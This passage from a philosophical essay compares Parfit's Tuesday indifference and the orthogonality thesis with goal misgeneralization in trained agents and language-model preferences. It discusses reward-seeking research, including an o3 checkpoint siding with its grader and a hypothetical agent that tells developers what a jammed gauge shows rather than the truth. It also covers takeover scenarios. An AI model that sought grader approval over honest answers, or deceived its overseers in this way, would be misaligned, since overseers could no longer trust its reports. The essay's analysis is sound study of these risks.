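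The change from 87% to 9% shows a kind of stability, because when the late checkpoint's beliefs changed, it largely stopped breaking promises but kept siding with the grader. However, a preference that persists when the model gets new information about how to satisfy it may not persist when the preference itself is challenged. To test this, researchers could have the model examine the case for and against caring about the grader's approval, then repeat the two-copy comparison on new tasks. If the gap stayed large, that would be better evidence that the model keeps this goal on reflection than a remark it made before breaking a promise.

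## How closely the learned goals match the imagined ones

Parfit could stipulate that his Tuesday man meets all four conditions, but none of the trained systems clearly meets more than one or two. The last column of the table shows whether each strange goal came from the reward, the situations that training covered, or a deliberate design.

| Case | Competent and informed | Wants it for itself | Gerrymandered boundary | Keeps it on reflection | Origin of the odd end |
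|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's Tuesday man | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if his preference is fixed | Parfit's stipulation |
| Agent that ran past the coin | Skilled, but little sign that it registered the coin | In a thin sense | No | Cannot reflect | Training situations |
| Mouse that went to the corner | Skilled, and registers the cheese | Possibly, though it may be a habit | Partly, since cheese counts for more near the corner | Cannot reflect | Training situations |
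| Agent that hoarded keys | Skilled, but chased pictures of keys it already had | Doubtful | No | Cannot reflect | Training situations |
| Agents that preferred certain shapes or colours | Skilled, and usually able to detect both objects | In a thin sense | Mostly no | Cannot reflect | Training situations and their order |
| Boat that circled the lagoon | Skilled, but had no information about the intended race | In a thin sense | No | Cannot reflect | Reward |
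| ChatGPT and its goblins | Yes | Little sign of it | Unclear | No settled view in one informal test | Reward, then reuse of the model's answers |
| Model trained to please a faulty judge | Skilled, but misinformed about reward models | Approval perhaps, chocolate no | Only in the judge's imagined tastes | Not tested | Deliberate design |
| Late o3 checkpoint | Mostly, apart from the beliefs researchers planted | Unknown, since approval may be a means | No | Not tested | Probably the reward, which followed the grader's verdict |

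The better informed a system is, the harder it is to conclude that it wants something for its own sake. A mouse that heads for an empty corner cannot be trying to impress anyone, so if it has any ends, reaching the corner is probably one of them. Because o3 knows more, it is more like Parfit's man, but it also has several possible reasons for seeking approval and may want it only as a means to something else.

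The goals that arose by accident have plainer boundaries than the one researchers designed, which is the only one built from a long list of arbitrary preferences. Langosco and colleagues sort the accidental goals in their experiments into directions (rightwards), locations (the corner), visual features (yellow) and instrumental goals (keys). People use these categories every day, and none contains an arbitrary exception.

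### Flies or small dark moving things

Each row of the table depends on a description of what the system was pursuing, but the same behaviour fits many descriptions. Philosophers have faced this problem when trying to explain what makes a mental state about one thing rather than another.

The simplest theory of mental content is that a mental state represents whatever causes it. Suppose someone glimpses a ball of crumpled paper and thinks "cat". Because paper caused the thought, the theory implies that the thought was about cats or crumpled paper, and that the person made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because the theory gives thoughts an either-or content they shouldn't have.

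A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and in its natural surroundings such things are usually flies. Its response might be aimed at flies or at small dark moving things. When the frog snaps at a pellet that an experimenter rolls past, it has made a mistake only if its response is aimed at flies.

Frogs that caught flies survived, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this doesn't settle whether frogs aim at flies or at small dark moving things. If the two always occurred together, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The standard reply is that a trait's function depends on what caused it to spread. Hearts pump blood and also make noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is their function.

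This reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because the frog got fed by detecting small dark moving things, so both the detecting and the feeding helped. Some philosophers conclude that the frog's state represents food, because food is what benefited the frog. Karen Neander argues that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system is sensitive to size, darkness and motion but not to nutritional value.

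The coin agent's case is much like the frog's. Training strengthened running right because it led to the coin, which brought the reward. If the goal is whatever brought the reward, the agent was aiming at the coin and went wrong when it ran past. If the goal depends on what the agent responds to, it was aiming to go right and succeeded, since the coin made little difference to its moves. The term "goal misgeneralization" assumes something like the second view. On the first view, the agent had the right goal but was bad at finding coins.

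There may be no single correct description of the goal that a network has learned. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* explains why philosophers resist the same conclusion about animals. They may disagree about whether certain neurons represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot, but they are reluctant to call the content indeterminate. If it were, many states in the human brain might also lack definite content, which fits badly with cognitive science. Finding a single correct description matters much less for a network that plays a platform game.

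### Grue and the coin agent's rival goals

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the trouble extends to all learning from experience. He invented the word *grue* for any object that is either green and first examined before a certain future time, t, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two generalisations imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t. Goodman asked why everyone takes only the first seriously.

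The record of a network's training leaves the same gap. Four goals would all have produced perfect play in the coin agent's training levels.

| Goal | Coin at the right-hand end, as in training | Coin moved elsewhere | Coin moved, and the end wall can be walked through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Get the coin | Takes the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| B. Reach the end wall | Takes the coin | Runs to the wall | Stops at the wall |
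| C. Move right | Takes the coin | Runs to the wall | Goes through the wall |
| D. Get the coin if it is at the right-hand end, otherwise move right | Takes the coin | Runs to the wall | Goes through the wall |

Moving the coin counted against A, and the open wall counted against B, but C and D predict the same result in every test that Langosco and colleagues ran. D is as contrived as grue. Another test could separate C from D by putting the coin on a high ledge at the right-hand end, out of the runner's way. An agent with goal D would climb to the coin, while one with goal C would run underneath. But if the agent ran underneath, someone could write a new goal with an exception for ledges, and there are endlessly many such goals. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might explain the behaviour, but say that finding one plausible proxy is enough for their purposes.

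Research on inferring rewards from behaviour distinguishes pairs of goals that never lead to different choices from pairs that sometimes do. An agent that values the coin at 10 and one that values it at 20, with everything else scaled to match, will always act alike, so the ambiguity between their goals is harmless. C and D do lead to different choices, but only in situations that the tests left out, where a hidden difference could cause trouble.

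Since the behaviour so far cannot favour C over D, any preference for C has to come from somewhere else. Bayes' rule makes this explicit:

P(C | behaviour) / P(D | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | C) / P(behaviour | D)] × [P(C) / P(D)]

C and D predict the observed behaviour equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1. That leaves the ratio of their prior probabilities, which are how likely each goal seemed before the tests. A common approach gives simpler goals higher priors. If each extra yes-or-no choice needed to specify a goal halves its prior, and D needs ten more than C, then C is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as D.

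The count depends on the language, though. Goodman pointed out that someone could start with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", as basic words and define green as grue before t and bleen afterwards. In that language, green is the word with the strange exception. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) describes a more general trick. Someone can take any theory, however absurd, define a symbol Ξ that combines all its assumptions, and write the theory as Ξ = 0, which is one very short assumption. Inventing a single verb for D would do the same.

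Scorzato's remedy is to count a theory as simple only if it stays short when written in measurable quantities. The theory has to list some basic quantities that people can measure directly, each with a central value and an ordinary margin of error. He argues that Ξ usually fails this requirement. Grue is a problem near the changeover time, because a small error about the date would change whether the same stone counts as grue.

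For networks, a rough counterpart to counting words in English is to ask what the network would have to detect to follow each goal. Moving right requires it to detect very little, since the agent can keep pressing in one direction and jump when something is in the way. D requires it to recognise the coin and work out whether it is at the end of the level. The evidence that the agent's last layers held almost no information about the coin therefore counts against D, whatever words people use to describe the goals.

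### Strange to whom

The learned goals seem odd because they differ from what the designers intended. "Move right" is a simple goal, and the same network would have been a success if the designers had wanted an agent that ran to the end of each level and had put the coin there as decoration. Similarly, a designer might want a mouse to guard a corner or a boat to hit as many targets as possible. The Tuesday man's preference, by contrast, would look odd whatever anyone had intended for him.

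Even a boundary that looks arbitrary to everyone may follow a real difference. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) discusses pictures that researchers altered to fool image-recognition networks. In a well-known example, a network recognises a photograph of a panda, but after a change too slight for people to see, it labels the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Because the two pictures look identical to people, treating them differently seems as unreasonable as treating Monday's pain differently from Tuesday's.

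Buckner describes experiments showing that such networks use patterns that people cannot see but that help to predict what is in a picture. Researchers had first suspected that the networks had fitted meaningless noise in their training data. But networks trained only on altered pictures classified ordinary new photographs well. When the experimenters removed from the training pictures the features that people cannot recognise, networks became harder to fool but also less accurate.

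Buckner connects this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's reply to Goodman. Quine suggested that people find green a natural category because noticing green things helped their ancestors survive. A network has a different history and may start with different categories. Buckner leaves open whether the patterns a network uses are real features of the world or side effects of the method, like lens flare in a photograph. Lens flare can still be useful for prediction, because it shows where the sun was.

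In a milder example from the coloured-shape mazes, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that training an agent to pursue one feature sometimes raised or lowered the value it placed on another. They call this *feature confusion* and relate it to how similarly the network represents the features. An agent that seems to have learned an unrelated preference may be treating as alike two things that people would distinguish.

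The Tuesday man might try a similar defence by defining *shmain* as pain that does not fall on a Tuesday. He would then have the simple goal of avoiding shmain, with no exceptions. But the version of him in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* cannot use this defence, because his pain feels the same every day. To avoid shmain, he needs both the ability to feel pain and a belief about the date, so the exception is still part of how his mind works even if he renames his goal.

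The word fits Indy better because something in him responds to shmain directly, and his detachment from pain does not depend on knowing the date. This may be why he seems less irrational.

### Simplicity as a standard for ends

An arbitrary exception in someone's psychology may be perfectly rational, but one argument that it isn't relies on an analogy with science. Nobody accepts the theory that all emeralds are green except those first examined after midnight tonight, because nothing supports the exception. If people should reject unsupported exceptions in their theories, perhaps they should also reject them in their ends. The Tuesday man would then be irrational in the same way as someone who believes the emerald theory, because he exempts some pains from his concern although nothing about those pains supports the exemption. This argument doesn't depend on his having a false belief or being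 inconsistent, so Hume's followers can't answer it by showing that his beliefs are true and that he is consistent.

They can reply that a theory is supposed to be true, or at least to predict correctly, so the color of emeralds found tomorrow may refute the theory with the odd exception. An end doesn't predict anything, so no discovery could show that the Tuesday man's end was false. Other people can dislike his end, pity him or try to stop him, but on this view they are acting on their own ends and haven't found an error in his.

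The reply assumes that simplicity matters in science because it leads to true theories, which is disputed. Scorzato accepts Hume's conclusion that past regularities cannot justify predictions, but argues that scientists still need some standard besides the evidence, because infinitely many theories fit any data. He also argues that it is a mistake to demand proof that this standard will lead to successful predictions. If scientists can reasonably prefer simple theories without such proof, a preference for simple ends may not need to lead to truth either. A Humean can answer that someone choosing between ends has nothing comparable to the predictions scientists must get right.

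A larger problem is that ranking goals by simplicity alone would put the paperclip maximizer above nearly everyone. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is far simpler than the goals of most people, who care about friendship, music, fairness and their own children.

The argument therefore has to apply only to exceptions that no relevant difference supports, not to goals that are merely complicated. That requires deciding which differences are relevant. Parents favour their own child over a very similar child next door, and most people think the relationship justifies this. The Tuesday man could claim that whether a pain falls on a Tuesday matters in the same basic way. Almost nobody would believe him, but the disagreement would be about what matters, which simplicity cannot settle.

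### Whether the systems have ends at all

A sceptic would say that none of this applies to trained networks, because they have no goals to criticise. On this view, a policy turns pixels or text into actions. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and observers find it convenient to say that the agent "wanted" to go right, but nothing in the network is satisfied when the agent gets there.

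Learning the wrong proxy doesn't prove that a system has a goal. Højmark and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. It made the same sort of mistake as the coin agent, but nobody would conclude that it had a goal involving hospitals. The game-playing agents do more, since they reach the same kind of outcome by different routes in levels they have never seen.

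According to Dung, the philosopher Patrick Butlin claims that systems trained purely by *supervised learning*, in which they learn to reproduce correct answers, cannot have goals. If he is right, the X-ray program had no goal. But every system in the table went through some reinforcement learning, so Butlin's claim doesn't apply to them.

The main alternative to scepticism is that people are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour better than other descriptions do. The agents-and-devices test is one attempt to make this idea precise. Brown and Young provide some of the best evidence that ascribing goals can predict behaviour. They found that a single list of scores usually predicted which object an agent would choose. They point out that one might have expected the agents to behave erratically when faced with unfamiliar pairs of objects, or to pursue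 the last goal they were trained on.

The mouse's goal is less clear-cut when judged by prediction. A rule that takes distances into account predicts its behaviour more accurately than "it goes for the cheese", so it is better described as having a pull towards cheese that varies with the layout of the maze. A defender of the predictive view can accept this, because a goal can be more or less definite.

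The network's internal workings also support describing the mouse as having a goal, though a sceptic might object that anyone able to calculate the network's every output would not need to mention goals. When Mini and colleagues altered the signals that track the cheese, they could use the goal description to predict that the mouse would go where the signals placed the cheese, not just to summarise its past behaviour. This shows that the description corresponds to something in the network, but not that the mouse cares about cheese as a person might.

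Højmark and colleagues define a model as reward-seeking only if its beliefs about its grader affect what it does, which is a stricter test than whether assuming the goal predicts its behavior. The late o3 checkpoint meets this standard in some tasks, so it is harder to dismiss its goal as just a convenient way to describe its behavior.

Even here, more than one description can fit the behaviour. In one transcript the researchers selected, a model wrote that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that choice. It would have looked like a model that served users if judged by its behaviour alone.

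### The nearest thing to a Tuesday

Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. To make an exception as arbitrary as his, an AI system would have to treat two things differently although they were alike in every other way that mattered to it. If the model trained to please a faulty judge wanted high ratings, its false beliefs about the judge gave it a reason for each of its dozens of apparent exceptions. ChatGPT's overuse of the word "pigeon" but not "frog" is also a poor example, because the difference may only reflect which words people have ordinary reasons to use.

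The mouse comes closest to the philosophers' imagined agents. Every piece of cheese earned the same reward, yet the mouse pursued cheese near the corner more reliably than cheese elsewhere. This pattern was not peculiar to one network, since Mini and colleagues found that distances in the maze had mostly the same influence on behavior in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in different regions.

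In some examples, researchers copied the cheese-tracking signals from one maze into another. When the copied signals placed the cheese near the corner, the mouse went to that location. When they placed it far from the corner, the mouse ignored it. Both signals normally indicate cheese, but the network's response depended on the location, much as the Tuesday man's response to a future pain depends on the date.

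The mouse's training explains this difference, because cheese had always been near the corner. Training caused the preference but doesn't give the mouse a reason for it, just as a childhood accident might explain the Tuesday man's indifference without justifying it. The mouse makes no judgement that the two pieces of cheese are equally good, whereas Parfit's man judges one of his two pains to be worse and disregards it anyway. The mouse's interest in cheese also fades gradually with distance, while Parfit's "Within-a-Mile" altruist stops caring at exactly one mile.

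## Whether strange ends survive greater capability

The systems in these cases range from a network that can do little besides run and jump to a language model that writes working programs. If their strange goals resulted only from limited ability, such goals should become rarer as AI improves. People who have thought hard about this disagree on whether that will happen, partly because they interpret the same failures in opposite ways.

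### Two readings of the failures

On the more pessimistic reading, these systems show that an AI can be skilled without having the intended goal, and a more capable system would pursue a strange goal more effectively. The boat that circled the lagoon steered well, and steering better would only have earned it more points there.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI built with current methods to kill everyone. They defend the idea behind this reading in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument resembles Arbital's story about people paid to make paperclips, but uses tiny titanium cubes instead. They add that a mind that made cubes for their own sake could understand morality perfectly well and "ace a written exam on ethics", but would still choose whichever option produced the most cubes.

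This argument is about which minds are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the orthogonality thesis does not cover which goals a training method makes easy or hard to instil. They separately claim that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's numbers, makes only complex, weird and unintended preferences disproportionately easy to instil.

On the more hopeful reading, the learned proxies are the kind of mistake learners outgrow. A small child may call every four-legged animal a dog, but stops after meeting a few cats. The CoinRun agent likewise learned to look for the coin once researchers moved it in 2% of the training levels. Better data, richer concepts and the ability to reflect should remove many more of these mistakes.

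*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a reason to expect this of language models in particular. They learn from human writing, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He also argues that any real intelligence needs such values to narrow its attention to what is relevant. Without them, it would face the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts matter to a decision. If 50 yes-or-no factors interact, for example, there are about a quadrillion combinations to consider.

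An intelligent agent needs some way to tell what is relevant, but that doesn't mean it must care about what people care about. A con artist pays close attention to what his victims value and uses it to rob them. Heylighen also holds that a language model's goals come from its users' prompts, not from any drive of its own. That fits most of what chatbots do, but ChatGPT brought up goblins when users hadn't asked for them.

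Dung discusses critics of orthogonality who connect intelligence with morality more directly. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine better than people at every kind of reasoning could also reconsider its goals, and should recognise that making paperclips isn't worthwhile. Railton suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, removing a system's moral sensitivity might damage its general intelligence.

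Dung replies that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A paperclip maximizer might write excellent ethics papers but have no motive to act on them. It could reconsider its goal, but adopting another would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason not to. People revise their ends, but Dung answers that their most basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, don't change, and that training may fix an AI system's goals independently of its reasoning in a way that has no human equivalent.

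Häggström's argument has three premises: there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. If all three are true, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the first premise, and 41% the third. But Dung points out that the third premise is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine declares that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, philosophers who accept this premise will say that it never really judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting".

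These replies work well against the claim that intelligence guarantees good ends. They leave Railton's suggestion largely intact, because he claims only that capable systems would tend to become morally sensitive by default. Designers can train an excellent game player on almost any reward, but Dung leaves open the possibility that only a narrower range of rewards can produce a system that handles a wide variety of complex real-world tasks.

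### Why greater ability cannot break a tie

A system's capability and the informativeness of its training usually improve together, and the hopeful reading conflates them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* helps to separate them with the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather. The AI could be an honest agent that reports what it believes, or an agent that reports whatever its developers would judge correct.

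Suppose, adapting the example, that the developers check answers about wind against a gauge, which works throughout training and jams afterwards without their noticing.

| Situation | Actual weather | Honest agent's answer | Second agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, gauge works | Windy | Windy | Windy |
| Training, gauge works | Calm | Calm | Calm |
| After training, gauge stuck at zero | Windy | Windy | Calm |

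If each correct answer earns one point, both agents have 1,000 points after 1,000 training questions and a million after a million, so their rewards don't favour one over the other. If both agents become more capable, the honest one can work out from other measurements that the gauge has jammed. The second can work this out too, and can also predict that the developers will be fooled. Each agent is now better at pursuing its own aim, but they still earn the same reward.

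The paper's formal result covers the most capable agents imaginable, which find the best policy after any change in their environment. A training strategy that accepts any such agent may produce one that simulates the evaluator rather than one that is honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct. Because the proof already assumes extreme capability, making the agent more capable would not avoid this problem.

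The theorem rules out certainty for strategies that depend only on what the agent does, so developers might still learn something by looking inside the network. It also doesn't show that the dishonest agent is likely, and the learner's inductive bias might favour honesty. Richer concepts could help here, because honesty may be an easy goal to learn for a model that has read a great deal about it. But the same reading teaches the model how people judge answers, which makes the rival goal easier to learn as well.

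Experiments with simpler systems also indicate that informative training and greater capability have different effects. Training the coin and maze agents on informative levels corrected their goals without enlarging their networks. When Pan and colleagues enlarged networks but kept the faulty rewards, true reward fell in five of nine cases. Similarly, o3's tendency to side with its grader grew on average during training meant to improve its abilities.

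Greater capability can help a system learn from revealing examples, but it may also make such examples harder for people to provide. In the weather case, the developers have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't directly reward correct answers about it. A model that knows more than its developers will face many questions of this kind.

### Whether language models have coherent values

Researchers can ask language models what they prefer and look for ends that nobody deliberately taught. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models repeatedly had to choose between two outcomes, and the researchers reversed the order of the options in some questions.

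The researchers then gave each outcome x a *utility*, a measure of how much the model favoured it. Because answers vary, each utility has an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the number in brackets is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

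Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more consistent answers. Larger models were less likely to prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Coin flips would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

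The models' values also became more alike as they became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is mainly because companies train their models on overlapping text. If that's right, the convergence doesn't show that intelligence leads to particular ends. Training equally capable models on very different texts would help show whether shared text or greater capability explains the convergence. Either way, the convergence counts against the idea that existing methods produce arbitrary goals.

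Some of the values were still strange. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. A concern for life that drops at a national border resembles that of Parfit's "Within-a-Mile" altruist. The model might deny having this preference if asked directly.

The ten-to-one figure is easy to over-interpret. To calculate such rates, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of N lives in each country:

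U(N) = a ln(N) + b

If a is the same for both countries, a rate of ten to one requires their values of b to differ by a × ln(10), or about 2.3a. When a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, a is small, so even a slight preference between countries produces a large rate. If a were 0.1, for example, a difference of 0.23 would be enough. With the variances used above, a model with that difference would choose the favoured country only 59% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal.

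Reasoning before answering also seems to weaken the effect. A comment on *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a rerun of these tests on newer models, quotes Mazeika as saying that reasoning "brings the exchange rates much closer to 1". The original figures may reflect snap judgements that a model would not make after reasoning. This favours the hopeful reading, though a model that reasons may also be working out which answer people would find acceptable.

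Two studies from 2026 examined how robust the preferences are. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function can fit a fixed set of choices without predicting new ones. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, each version better than the last in one respect. As a hypothetical example, a new treatment might slightly ease a disease's symptoms in the first version and cure it permanently in the seventh. The models then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. They should never choose an improved version less often than the one before it, but on average only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences passed this test.

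That is less bad than it sounds, because one small dip makes a whole sequence fail. If each of the six steps independently went the right way 92% of the time, about 61% of sequences would pass. The effect of size is stronger evidence against the claim that coherence grows with capability.

| Model | Sequences passed without reasoning | Sequences passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
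| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mini did better than the larger standard model under both conditions, and reasoning helped all three. But GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, did worse with reasoning, passing 70.7% of sequences with it and 79.5% without it. Ajayi and colleagues also caution that companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, so the effect of size alone is hard to isolate.

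Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between the same outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. Yet about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks, and for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest.

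For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. The number fell to two regions for a video script and to none for the other tasks. Among the five models, Claude was the most sensitive to the task and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least. Trhlik and colleagues did not test whether the models' own preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted.

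Even consistent preferences may have little influence on behaviour. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, models wrote no better for outcomes they favoured, and neither a larger gap in utility nor the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made a detectable difference. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) concludes more confidently that language models have an intrinsic value system with a measurable structure, which depends partly on the model's environment. This conclusion is compatible with Trhlik and colleagues' results if "intrinsic" allows values to vary with context, but a model should also try harder for an end it pursues for its own sake.

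### People and reproductive fitness

Humans are the most familiar example of intelligent agents that did not adopt the aim of the process that shaped them. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it gave people desires for food, sex, status and company, which used to serve that end. People now understand this, yet they still use contraception, and very few treat having as many descendants as possible as their purpose in life. Evidently, people can understand where a desire came from without replacing it with the goal it once served.

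This supports the pessimistic reading, because human intelligence has mostly made people better at getting what they already wanted. But it is unclear how far the comparison extends to AI. Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that natural selection could not have given humans a direct desire for reproductive fitness, since nobody had that concept until recently. Language models, by contrast, learn what helpfulness and honesty mean early in training, before developers try to make them helpful and honest. A system can understand a concept without caring about it, but the concept is more likely to shape what the system wants if the system already understands it when developers try to instill it.

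Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses that the animals in each generation go through billions of steps of learning and lose what they learned when they die, while selection slightly changes the mix of inherited traits. AI training adjusts the network itself and keeps the result. Pope uses this difference to argue against predictions that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, but it also bears on goals, because developers can reward the behaviour they want and adjust the system many times, whereas evolution had to work through genes.

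More direct training still doesn't determine which goal a system learns, as the CoinRun agent showed. The human example therefore remains useful as proof that an intelligent agent can understand its origins and keep its proxies, but it's a poor basis for estimating how often trained systems will do the same.

### Whether compression or selection favours some ends

Intelligence might change a system's goals without making them more moral. Some alignment researchers think it would make them simpler. Better understanding often compresses knowledge, as when Newton's laws replaced separate rules for falling apples and orbiting planets. If a system represents its goals in the same way as its beliefs, pressure to compress its beliefs may also compress its goals. The simplest goals might resemble filling the universe with copies of some tiny pattern, so a very intelligent system could end up with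 a goal like making paperclips.

The weak point of the compression argument is the step from beliefs to goals. Someone who learns that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen has a new description of water but still wants to drink it. Animals also suggest the opposite trend, since a dog wants more complicated things than a single-celled organism does, and a mathematician may want to prove theorems that most people can't understand. If the argument did work, it would count against both sides, because greater intelligence would make strange ends more likely but far from arbitrary.

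*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, predicts that capable systems will converge on a different end, intelligence itself. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But such a machine would have to preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, resist improvements to its own motives, and compete with rivals that had neither constraint. The essay therefore expects that, among systems that compete and improve themselves, those that value greater intelligence for its own sake will win.

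The usual reply is that a paperclip maximizer would also seek intelligence, as a means to more paperclips. The essay accepts this but argues that the extra goal would put the agent at a disadvantage, and that selection would therefore work against it. Nobody knows how large the disadvantage would be. It could be negligible until the agent acts on the goal, just as a company whose owner plans to give all the profits to a cat sanctuary can compete perfectly well until the money is given away.

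Selection also needs continuing competition. A system with a foolish goal might win once and then suppress every rival, which the essay calls the real crux, although even that system would have to stay clever to keep control. A reader raises a different problem in a comment, that ants are enormously successful without much intelligence. In a world of cheap, fast-copying AI systems, numbers and variety might matter more for success than depth of thought.

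The essay draws some support from human history. As people's knowledge grew, their inherited drives extended beyond their original objects. The desire to explore the next valley, for example, eventually led to maps of the early universe. But such changes can make a proxy goal stranger as easily as wiser. The essay also lists findings that would count against its view, including capable models that keep their literal training targets through large changes in how they understand the world.

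### Strange motives and safe behaviour

Both readings tend to assume that strange ends would be dangerous in a very capable system. Carlsmith questions this while accepting that the motives of current AI systems may well be alien. He agrees that a superintelligence that optimised the whole future for slightly wrong values could leave a world almost worthless to people. But he thinks developers don't need to build anything like that, and could instead aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to take power.

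The refusal would come from motives about actions rather than long-term outcomes. Suppose an AI is told to make money without breaking the law. It checks whether each possible action is illegal and rejects those that are. It doesn't try to minimise the total number of crimes, so it would refuse to break the law today even if refusing led it to break several laws next year. The network might recognise illegality in a very inhuman way, but this matters only if it misjudges actions in situations it actually encounters.

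Carlsmith compares this with image recognition. Networks make mistakes no person would, such as mistaking a subtly altered image of a panda for a gibbon, but they can still be reliable enough on new images for practical use. He also complains that people who treat AI misbehaviour as evidence that alignment is hard often ignore the many cases where models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

The comparison is weakest for systems that plan. An AI trying hard to make money may look for actions that its rule doesn't forbid, whereas a photograph doesn't search for blind spots in the network classifying it. Carlsmith recognises this danger and thinks alien motives also make behaviour harder to predict. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange drives to reject chances to seize power, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could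 work.

### Consequences for the three versions of the thesis

The orthogonality thesis can mean that capable agents with strange ends are possible, that they are no harder to build than others, or that people are likely to build them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk defend the first claim and then assume the last.

| Evidence | Possible | No harder to build | Likely |
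|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agents with odd goals | Some support, limited by how little most of them understood | Little bearing | Support where training was uninformative or the reward was faulty |
| Tied rewards | Support, since equally capable agents can have different goals | Little bearing | Shows a risk, but not its size |
| Language models' preferences | Weak support, because the preferences may not guide behaviour | Little bearing | Evidence against arbitrary goals, but not against local oddities |
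| Humans and reproductive fitness | Strong support for keeping a proxy after understanding its origin | Little bearing | One example, from a very different process |
| Compression and selection | Compatible | A challenge, if strange goals carry a running cost | Evidence against arbitrary goals, if either argument works |

The middle column is nearly empty because almost no experiment compares how hard it is to instil strange and ordinary ends in equally capable systems. Training on human text probably makes some ends much easier to instil than others, but this doesn't refute the strong thesis as Arbital states it, which is about whether an agent would have to reason worse to pursue a strange end. A goal can be hard to instil with today's training methods without making the agent that has it any less intelligent.

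How likely a strange end is depends on what kind of end it is. None of this evidence makes paperclips a probable goal for a system trained mainly on human writing. An end close to something that training rewarded, such as a grader's approval, is much more likely, because greater capability helps a system pursue it and good performance in training may never reveal it.
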